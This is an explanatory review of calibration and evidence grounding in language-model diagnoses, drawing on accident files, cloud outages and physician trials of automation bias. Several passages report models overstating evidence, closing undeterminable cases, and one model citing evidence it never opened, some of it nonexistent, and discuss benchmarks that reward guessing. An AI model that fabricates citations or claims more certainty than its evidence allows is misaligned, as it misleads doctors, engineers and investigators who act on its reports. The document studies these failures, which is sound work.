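# Calibrated uncertainty and evidence grounding in diagnoses by language models

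## What a language model's diagnosis claims

A diagnosis is an inference from observed findings to the cause that best explains them. Doctors diagnose patients, engineers diagnose failing computer services, and investigators diagnose crashes and defective products. Large language models, programs that learn from large collections of text to generate new text, now propose diagnoses in all of these fields, usually in a few fluent paragraphs that name a cause and cite some evidence for it. Anyone who has to act on such a diagnosis needs to judge how likely the named cause is to be right and whether the cited evidence supports it. Research on calibration addresses the first question, and research on grounding addresses the second.

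Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, gave several models the file of a small-aircraft accident and asked each for the cause. They had anonymised the file, but its details match an accident at Gorham, New Hampshire, in June 2016. *Aviation Accident Summary ERA16LA220* (Aviation Accident Summaries) reproduces the official text on that accident from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The aircraft lifted off twice and settled back onto the runway. On the third attempt it reached about 20 feet and hit trees. The fuel was clean, the load was within limits and the weather did not favour carburettor ice. One finding suggested an engine problem. A mechanic reported that compression was below 50 psi in the No. 2 cylinder and in the mid-70s in the others. He was supposed to run that test under a federal inspector's supervision, but he did maintenance work and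 then ran it unsupervised. Investigators could not reach him afterwards and had no maintenance records. The NTSB attributed the accident to a partial loss of engine power "for undetermined reasons", and added that the pilot should have aborted the takeoff.

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with no special training for investigations, took the compression reading as proof of a serious engine defect, named engine failure as the cause and declared the case closed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much stronger model from Google, named only the loss of power and wrote that the mechanical reason for the low compression could not be determined, but it also closed the case. A version of Qwen3.5-9B that Bi and colleagues had trained on worked examples left the case open, on the ground that an unsupervised test does not establish an engine failure during the flight. Each model was run only once on this case, but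 by the main grader's count, Qwen3.5-9B without this training overstated its evidence in 97% of its answers across the study's test cases.

Qwen's citation was real, and the cylinder reading is in the file. The mistake was to infer "the engine failed" from "a mechanic reported one low reading". This is usually called overstatement, which means presenting as established what the evidence only suggests. Nobody knows whether the engine failed because of that cylinder, but it may well have, so the model's diagnosis could be true.

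### Four properties of a diagnosis

A diagnosis is correct if the cause it names is the actual cause. It is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often such diagnoses are correct, so about 80% of diagnoses given at 80% confidence should be correct. It is grounded if the evidence the model received or retrieved supports its claims. It is useful if it helps somebody choose the next action. A model's diagnosis can have any of these properties without the others, though people tend to assume they go together because they often do in a good human expert.

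In a British rail accident from the same study, a train door closed on a man's coat and the train departed. Qwen3.5-9B correctly named the trapped coat, but it cited six items of evidence that it had never opened, two of which did not exist. A reader who followed the citations could not have distinguished this answer from a lucky guess.

A model can be more confident than the evidence justifies even when its answer is roughly right. Bi and colleagues took the file of an air-bag defect and removed the two items on which the reference conclusion rested: the manufacturer's campaign to repair faulty connectors, and a set of crash tests with the air bags disabled. The file still held 5,235 warranty claims for replacing modules or connectors, which show that something was failing but not what. The untrained model still reached a firm conclusion, blaming the module and connector assemblies. The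 official finding was faulty connectors, so acting on the answer would have done no harm, but it would have taught the user to trust a degree of certainty that the file could not support.

The reverse case, a well-cited error, is harder to catch. Suppose a patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on the chest X-ray, and a model proposes pneumonia, citing all three. A check confirms each citation, and the inference is reasonable. But the shadow turns out to be a tumour with an infection behind it, so the diagnosis has missed the more serious disease.

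A model can be well calibrated without helping a doctor tell patients apart. *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 660 hospital patients, 11% of whom had congestive heart failure. A program that assigned each patient an 11% chance of heart failure would be perfectly calibrated on that group, but it would not help a doctor decide whom to examine first.

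Too much caution can also do harm. In another aviation case, the engine quit after the pilot switched to the left fuel tank. Tests showed that fuel could reach the engine from that tank only when an added ferry-tank valve was off, and investigators had found the valve on, with no guard over it. One of the trained models reported all of this accurately, called the valve's role plausible but unproven, and left the case open. That answer is well grounded, but it would give an aircraft owner who relied on it little reason to fit a guard. A wrong diagnosis, on the other hand, can still be useful. If a model blames an outage on a memory leak in last night's software release, and the real fault is a bad setting in the same release, withdrawing the release still fixes the outage.

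The four properties also become apparent at different times. A person can check grounding immediately in each case by opening the cited items. Correctness often becomes clear only later, if at all, and calibration can be assessed only across many diagnoses. When the person has to make a decision, grounding is therefore often the only one of these three that they can inspect directly.

### What people do with a diagnosis

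Clinicians use a diagnosis to choose tests and treatments. They start from a pre-test probability, an estimate of how likely a disease is before a given test, and revise it as results arrive. Gao and colleagues point out that a model that outputs only "pneumonia" omits the probability, which the clinician needs most, since a 20% chance and a 90% chance have very different implications. The sensible next step may be another test at 20% and treatment at 90%.

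Engineers who run large computer services use the term root cause analysis for finding the original fault behind a failure in a technical system. Their diagnoses lead to action within minutes. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists actions that a diagnosis may trigger: returning to an earlier version of the software, limiting the load, moving traffic elsewhere or restarting a service. The engineers have only partial measurements of the system, and they have to decide both what probably broke and whether the evidence justifies the action. In some companies, an automated system acts on the diagnosis with no person involved.

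Accident and defect investigators work slowly and publish a finding. In response, manufacturers repair or recall products, and regulators and operators change their rules. "Cause undetermined" is a respectable and common finding. Official reports left the cause undetermined in 123 of the 142 US aviation cases that Bi and colleagues kept for their dataset.

How soon people discover a wrong diagnosis also varies widely. If a rollback was the wrong remedy, the service stays down and the engineers know within the hour. A patient's failure to improve on antibiotics is a slower and less reliable sign of error. A wrong finding about a crash may never be contradicted, because the wreck is gone and nobody reopens the file. The less feedback a setting provides, the more people have to rely on the certainty expressed in the diagnosis.

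### Why models sound sure

Part of the explanation is how models are trained. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to continue text the way its training text would. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this produces false statements even if the training text contains none. A model can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but birthdays follow none. It can therefore learn what a sentence about a birthday looks like without learning the date, and it then writes a well-formed sentence with a made-up date. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Comparing the answers makes it obvious that the model didn't know, but any one of them alone looks like a fact.

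The proof uses the simpler task of sorting an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and those above a certain cut-off can be classed as valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate when sorting them, minus two correction terms. These terms are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is calibrated in a weak sense. A simpler bound follows for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

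That figure does not apply to diagnosis. It concerns facts recalled from training, before later stages of training correct some of the errors, whereas the cause of a particular crash has to come from the evidence in the file. The gap between form and content plausibly does carry over, because a model can write in the tone of an investigator's conclusion without having the grounds for one. The model's internal probabilities do not close this gap by themselves, because they are probabilities of words. As Gao and colleagues stress, the probability of the next word is different from the probability that a patient has the disease.

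Later training teaches models to hold back from guessing to some extent, but most tests of language models reward guessing. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns an average of 0.2 points, while a blank earns 0, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, and the tenth gives partial credit.

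The remedy they propose is an old one from school examinations: charge for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1, a blank 0, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1−t), where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering. Multiplying by 1 − t and simplifying leaves p − t, so answering pays exactly when p is greater than t. A cost of 1 sets the bar at 50%, a cost of 3 sets it at 75%, and a cost of 9 sets it at 90%. (The 2025 preprint prints the cost for 75% as 2, which is a slip.) The table gives the expected score from answering at several levels of confidence. A blank scores 0 throughout.

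| Chance of being right | Wrong answer costs 0 | Costs 1 | Costs 3 | Costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add some evidence that the incentive matters in practice in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the argument. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's older model o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters of it wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy. The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on four models that were at the frontier in late 2025. Each model generated two answers independently and abstained if they disagreed.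 This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would have rejected the safeguard.

This doesn't show that any developer did so, or that grading accounts for most of the overconfidence people see. It does show that grading encourages overconfidence, and tests of diagnosis do too. According to Bi and colleagues, existing benchmarks for agents that diagnose score whether the model found the cause but not whether it should have reached a conclusion at all. More capable models will not solve this problem, because some questions, as in the Gorham accident, cannot be answered from the available evidence. A test can handle such cases only if its writers make "undetermined" the correct answer.

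### Missing evidence and lasting uncertainty

When a model rightly abstains but outputs only "I don't know", the reader can't tell whether another test would reduce the doubt. Another test can help when the missing evidence is obtainable, but in some cases the doubt would persist after every remaining test.

Just after the crash at Gorham, a supervised compression test would have shown whether to believe the low reading. In a June 2011 accident involving a Grumman AA-5A, according to the NTSB, the pilot felt that the engine was short of power during the initial climb, and the aircraft settled into trees. Fire then made it impossible to inspect the fuel and ignition systems. One cylinder again showed low compression, but the examination could not establish whether it was already weak before the impact or whether the impact and fire had weakened it, according to the copy of the record in RecallCheck's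 *GRUMMAN AMERICAN AVN. CORP. AA-5A*. Repeating the test would not resolve this doubt, because it would give the same reading.

Statisticians similarly distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world. These terms fit diagnosis a little awkwardly. The Grumman's engine lost power for a definite reason, so strictly speaking the doubt about it is epistemic, even though nobody can now resolve it. For a person who has to act, it is more practical to ask whether an available test could still change the answer.

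Whether more evidence can reduce a doubt may change during an investigation. Once the mechanic at Gorham had worked on the aircraft alone, a follow-up examination was no longer possible, and a doubt that one properly run test might have reduced became permanent. Restarting a failed server can wipe the memory that held the trace of the fault. Giving antibiotics before taking a blood sample can keep the bacteria from growing in the laboratory. In each case, acting too early can destroy the evidence that would have shown whether the action was right, which is one reason to name the missing test before anyone acts.

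JustDiag, the system that Bi and colleagues built for computer outages, distinguishes two kinds of unresolved investigation. An investigation can end as "need more evidence", meaning that useful checks remain, or as "stalled", meaning that further checks are unlikely to decide between the remaining explanations. Three of the 66 real incidents in their evaluation ended as stalled. For a stalled case, JustDiag still reports the best current explanation, its rivals, the conflicts in the evidence and any checks it can still recommend. An engineer can use this report to choose, for instance, a remedy that does little harm under any of the remaining explanations. A bare "60% likely" would not show whether the engineer should run the next test or stop testing and decide.

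## How confident wrong diagnoses change what people do

When a model states a wrong diagnosis with more certainty than the evidence supports, the harm depends on whether the reader catches the mistake. Some readers accept the diagnosis even though they have information that contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Aviation researchers described it first, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

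Anchoring is a related habit in which people start from the first answer they meet and adjust it too little. That answer can come from a machine or a colleague, but when it is their own first impression, anchoring can make them reject good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Their median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that some physicians kept their first diagnosis and dismissed correct suggestions from GPT-4.

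### From a suggestion to a decision

The fever, cough and chest shadow of the patient described earlier suggest pneumonia, but the patient has a tumour with an infection behind it. Suppose the model proposes pneumonia before the doctor has formed a view. The doctor then reads the X-ray with pneumonia in mind, and the findings fit. The doctor already has an answer, so feels less need to ask what else could cause the shadow. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites aviation research in which automated cues appeared to make people less likely to look for further information or think hard about what they had.

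The doctor could still check the answer, but doing so properly takes much of the work of making a diagnosis. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cite earlier research reporting that people defer more to an automated answer when it is harder to verify. So the doctor prescribes antibiotics without ordering a scan.

That decision combines an error of commission, prescribing based on the wrong advice, with an error of omission, not ordering the scan because the advice didn't mention a tumour. A text that names only one cause can lead to both errors at once because it doesn't mention any other cause.

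Researchers have documented each kind separately with older, simpler tools. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of software that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted the software's incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study of silent advice, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% working alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small and the researchers had deliberately filled the set with AI errors, but the readers seem to have taken a missing prompt as a sign that there was no cancer.

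A tool can have this effect and still do good overall. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Readers in that trial may also have missed some cancers because the AI missed them, but the AI helped them find a larger number of others.

Anchoring also depends on when the advice arrives. In August 2026, Xu, Hu and colleagues published an experiment on skin disease with nearly 800 people, including members of the public and primary care physicians. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, both groups deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Early advice can also help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer,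 Hendriks and colleagues (2026) cite research on older diagnostic aids in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when they came before the physicians had a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. These findings are compatible, because whether an early anchor helps or harms depends on whether it is right.

### Experienced readers and wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment on automation bias in diagnosis predates the use of language models for the task. In that 2023 study, which Sánchez describes in detail, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers wrote a suggested rating for each image, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

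The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For those with moderate experience the two figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for the most experienced they were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestion was only a category, with no accompanying text, but it was enough to mislead most of the readers. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to a working clinic, where AI products make fewer errors and a rating has consequences for a patient.

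### The planted-error trial

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran a comparable test with a language model between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, alongside conventional resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unmodified recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

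The trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Using the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The table gives the results, with statistically adjusted differences.

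| Outcome | Unmodified advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw sound advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the cases where they appeared, an average loss of 14 points across all six cases means a loss of about 28 points on the three affected ones. That figure includes physicians who never opened the model's advice, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

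Under the weights in the registry entry, the most accurate top diagnosis earns 18 points and each plausible alternative earns 1. The reasoning score therefore depends heavily on the top diagnosis, so the two outcomes are not independent confirmations of each other. The sample was also small. The pre-registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), planned for 25 physicians in each group and a smallest detectable difference of 8 points. The observed difference was well above that, and chance is an unlikely explanation for it.

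Qazi and colleagues showed that a large effect remained after 20 hours of training, which explicitly covered evaluating model output. As Sánchez points out, the trial cannot show what the training achieved, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done much worse.

### When the right answer is missing from the list

The researchers in the Lahore trial wrote the errors themselves, whereas *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used errors a model had made. Its 28 physicians, who ranged from doctors just out of residency to consultant haematologists, read hospital admission records of patients with rare blood diseases. Each physician diagnosed five cases, first alone, then after seeing the ten diagnoses that OpenAI's o1 model ranked most likely, and finally after reading the model's reasoning.

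The model helped the less experienced doctors. Before seeing its list, doctors just out of residency and specialists in other fields scored significantly below the haematologists. Afterwards, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. The haematologists did not improve significantly.

Yu and colleagues called the model's output "biased" when the right diagnosis was missing from the list. In those cases, the odds that a physician's answer stayed the same or got worse were about 46 times as high as in the others. The 95% interval runs from 6 to 5,868, so the data support the direction of the effect but leave its size almost unknown. Reading the model's reasoning did not remove the effect.

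This result is limited evidence of misleading advice because the outcome combines answers that got worse with answers that did not change. A physician who started with the wrong diagnosis, read a list that lacked the right one and kept the original answer counts towards the 46. A useless list would produce the same pattern as a harmful one, because neither can supply the missing diagnosis. The study shows that the benefit disappears when the model misses the disease, but not how often a bad list led a physician to abandon a correct answer. The physicians rated the biased outputs as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they noticed the problem in time.

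The design may also have limited the harm, because each physician had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's. Answering first made people less deferential in the skin-disease experiment.

### What the comparisons isolate

Qazi and colleagues compared wrong advice with right advice from the same model, so the difference between the groups is the effect of the advice's content. The study had no third group working without a model, so it can't show whether the physicians given flawed advice would have done better without it.

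In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 medical students who had not yet started clinical training. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) describe the set-up in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing examination, with no AI explanations, correct ones, or authoritative but flawed ones. Compared with no explanation, misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it. Students who received misleading explanations also tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong, so they had lost some of the doubt that would normally prompt a student to ask for help.

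Experienced doctors seem less swayed by wrong diagnoses. In the skin-disease experiment, according to Columbia DBMI, explanations from a language model raised the public's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong and gave a convincing rationale. However, Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the public judged whether a mole was cancerous, while the physicians had to list possible skin diseases, so expertise may not account for the whole difference. The physicians' result is also hard to reconcile with the large effect in Lahore, though this may be partly because Qazi's team planted errors that were meant to be subtle.

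Spitzer and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on specialists. They recruited 101 US radiologists, showed each one 20 cases with scans, and assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, which included mistakes. The last column of the table shows how often the radiologists' answer matched the model's when the model was wrong. The rates are given as ranges because they varied with whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

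| Output from GPT-4 | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone (95% interval) | Agreement with wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first item | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

On these numbers, a ranked list was far more misleading than a reasoned argument for one diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so readers stop thinking of others. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, and some may have been more tempting than others. A radiologist could also reach the same wrong diagnosis independently, and the last column would count that as following the model. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared when the researchers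 kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but it remained when they analyzed all cases and adjusted for whether the model was correct.

Other studies did not find that showing the reasoning helps. It made no significant difference to the physicians who diagnosed rare blood diseases, and Zewe reports that the physicians in the skin-disease experiment did best when they saw only a prediction. Research has not settled whether explanations help specialists catch errors.

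None of these experiments shows that a fluent or confident tone caused the harm. The wrong advice may have misled people simply because it was plausible and came from a source they trusted. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. In the mammography study, the suggestion contained no prose, so fluent wording can't explain its effect.

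### Wording, length and belief

Keeping a recommendation the same while varying the text around it helps show how tone affects people. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with 257 medical students in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. The students were prescribing rather than diagnosing, but they faced the same problem of whether to trust the advice. For each of 15 patients, they divided 100 percentage points among five medicines, saw GPT-4o's recommendation with or without an explanation, and divided the points again. The model was right 73% of the time.

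Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, explanations lowered their accuracy by 4.9 points and made them more certain. Khanna and colleagues argue that the model writes equally persuasive explanations for right and wrong answers, and that readers treat a good explanation as a sign of a good answer. Stating probabilities did not prevent this harm. Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when the model gave its top two choices with percentages, compared with 3.1 points when it named only one medicine.

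This isolates the effect of having an explanation, but the explanation's medical arguments, extra length or assured style could each have persuaded the students.

For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 members of the US public to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and the questions came from school and professional exams and trivia quizzes.

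The first experiment used the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers measured discrimination, the chance that a participant gave more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities for their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in those probabilities about which answers were doubtful. Participants also mostly overestimated the accuracy of the answers to the examination questions.

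In the second experiment the researchers rewrote the explanations. They instructed each model to say that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. Across participants, each question appeared in all nine versions, so the answer stayed the same while the text around it changed. Two results bear on diagnosis:

- Participants believed an answer more when the text expressed more certainty. This held for all three models.
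- Participants also believed an answer more when the explanation was longer, but the length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

Tone and length can change what people believe about an identical answer. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording reflects its internal confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two matched. Participants' estimates became better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the examination questions did not improve, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. A doctor could order a test or ask a colleague, so accurate signals of doubt may help professionals more than they helped these participants.

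This does not yet show that a confident tone makes doctors accept wrong diagnoses. The participants were not experts, and they estimated that they would have answered fewer than half of the examination questions correctly. They had no patient to examine, and they reported beliefs about a quiz answer, whereas a doctor decides on treatment. The study also did not fully separate wording from content, because the "not sure" explanations often added reasons for doubt. In one of them, the model correctly answered that two carts that stick together after a collision have the same velocity, but then suggested that they might be moving in different directions. That argument, rather than the words "not sure", could have lowered a reader's confidence.

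There is good evidence that wrong advice misleads many doctors and that a confident tone increases belief among the public. It is reasonable to infer that a confident tone makes doctors follow wrong advice more often. However, Sánchez, who last searched the literature in August 2026, found no study that directly tested whether fluent language worsens automation bias in physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, tests a remedy for the bias. An experiment could test the inference by giving two groups of physicians the same wrong diagnosis with the same supporting findings. One group would read "this is pneumonia" and the other "this may be pneumonia", and the experiment would compare how many physicians in each group ordered a scan.

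### From experiments to everyday work

Experimenters plant many errors because they need enough of them to measure. Half of the recommendations in one arm of the Lahore trial were wrong, and 30% of the test images in the mammography study had wrong suggestions. In everyday use the total effect depends on how often the model errs. If advice improves accuracy by g points when it is right and reduces it by h points when it is wrong, a model that is right with probability p changes average accuracy by

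p · g − (1 − p) · h

points, which is positive when p is greater than h/(g + h). With the figures for the public in the skin-disease experiment, 13 and 21, the AI has to be right about 62% of the time before its explained advice helps on average. With the figures from Khanna and colleagues, adding an explanation to advice that the students already had pays off above about 44%. At their model's actual accuracy of 73%, explanations brought a net gain of 3.3 points.

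These break-even points treat all errors as equally harmful, but a missed tumour is worse than a needless scan. They also assume that g and h stay fixed as models improve. A reader who has seen a hundred correct diagnoses in a row may check the next one less carefully, so h could rise as errors become rarer. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to build trust.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics that compared the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot named PreA with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This gives some reassurance that physicians did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, which would probably have made the notes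 differ. But the comparison covered all patients together, so it could easily have missed physicians who deferred to the chatbot only in the few cases where it was wrong.

All of these experiments concern medical decisions or quiz questions, so applying their results to engineers and investigators is an inference. Parts of the mechanism should apply to them too, since automation bias first drew attention in cockpits and does not depend on medical knowledge. If people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, an engineer should be fairly safe from a model that wrongly blames a memory leak, because one graph of memory use can refute it. A wrong claim that two services interfere only under heavy load would be more dangerous, because testing it could take hours while the outage continues.

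## How to score a stated confidence

To check calibration, an evaluator must first decide which diagnoses count as correct, and that decision can reverse the result. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The correct diagnosis came first on the model's list in 52% of cases and appeared somewhere on the list in 78.3%. Counting near misses raises the figure to 97.9%, according to a summary of the later *Science* version by epocrates, a medical reference service. If the model had stated 75% confidence in every case, it would look badly overconfident when only the top diagnosis counted, nearly calibrated when any place on the list counted, and badly underconfident when near misses counted too.

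### What counts as a right diagnosis

An exact-match rule counts a diagnosis as correct only if the true cause is ranked first. It suits cases where someone will act on a single diagnosis, such as an engineer deciding which service to restart. A top-k rule counts the true cause anywhere in the first k entries, often five or ten, which suits a tool meant to remind a doctor of possibilities. A larger k makes a match more likely, so scores are comparable only at the same k.

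The stated confidence has to refer to the event being scored. *Verbalized Uncertainty in Medical AI* (2026) reports that language models moved from overconfidence to underconfidence when the prompt asked for the five most likely diagnoses instead of one. If a prompt asks for "your confidence" next to five diagnoses, it is unclear whether the number applies to the first diagnosis or the whole list. It is safer to ask for the probability that the list contains the true cause.

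A diagnosis can also be right but too vague to use. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of root cause analysis for cloud outages, separates correct predictions into precise and imprecise ones. In one of its incidents, Google customers could not attach files to support cases. One model's diagnosis was "a failure in the file upload functionality", probably in the backend service, the interface or the database. This restates the symptom and names most of the places where the fault could be. A model could give such answers with high, well-calibrated confidence and still not help anyone. Evaluators should set the required level of detail before they see the answers, ideally so that it distinguishes causes that call for different actions.

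Some evaluators give partial credit instead. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, use ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, which is a tree with four levels. They add to each diagnosis every category above it in the tree, which turns the true diagnoses into a set C and the model's diagnoses into a set Ĉ. Precision is the share of Ĉ that also lies in C, recall is the share of C that also lies in Ĉ, and the score combines them:

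2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the patient has influenza and the model's only answer is pneumonia. The two diseases share a chapter of the tree (respiratory diseases) and a section ("influenza and pneumonia"), but not the two more specific levels. Half of each set matches, so the score is 0.5. An answer of migraine scores 0.

Hierarchical scoring changed the rankings greatly. Among 22 models from 2025 or earlier that each listed five diagnoses for 730 synthetic patients, MediPhi, a small medical model, came 20th on top-5 accuracy and second on the hierarchical score. But diagnoses that are close in a classification can have very different consequences. ICD-10 puts angina and heart attack in the same section, so a model that mistook a heart attack for angina would get half credit for a potentially fatal error.

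Partial credit also makes a stated probability ambiguous. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret medical images, compares the probability of the model's top diagnosis with a graded score for how good that diagnosis was. Under such a rule, a model should state 50% both when its answer is certain to be half right and when it is equally likely to be entirely right or entirely wrong. It is simpler to choose a cut-off, such as the "exact or very close" standard that Brodeur and colleagues use for some comparisons, and count every diagnosis that meets it as right.

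Graders also make mistakes. In the same study, two physicians independently scored the o1-preview lists and agreed in 84% of cases. If graders mark a random 8% of answers wrongly, the answers that a perfectly calibrated model gives with 95% confidence will appear to be right only about 88% of the time, and the model will look overconfident.

Excluding cases tends to make a model look better than it is, even though it is the easiest way to handle cases whose true cause is unknown. Cortico's medical safety benchmark, *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, reports that 27.0% of answers on the excluded cases were unsafe according to its reference, compared with 14.8% on the cases it kept. Bi and colleagues keep unsolved cases and count "cause undetermined" as the correct answer for them. If a model states a probability that the file does not establish the cause, an evaluator can then score it like any other confidence,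 using the official finding as the outcome.

### Calibration in 100 diagnoses

Suppose a model gives 100 diagnoses, 63 of them right, at three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |

A reliability diagram plots these groups, usually called bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the 50% group lies on the diagonal and the other two lie below it, which indicates overconfidence.

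The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.13.

When a model gives many different probabilities, evaluators usually sort them into ten bins of equal width and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. Since ECE ignores the direction of the gaps, it helps to also report average confidence minus overall accuracy. In the example, this is 76% minus 63%, or 13 points of overconfidence. This difference is not enough on its own, because it could be zero for a model that is overconfident on some answers and equally underconfident on others.

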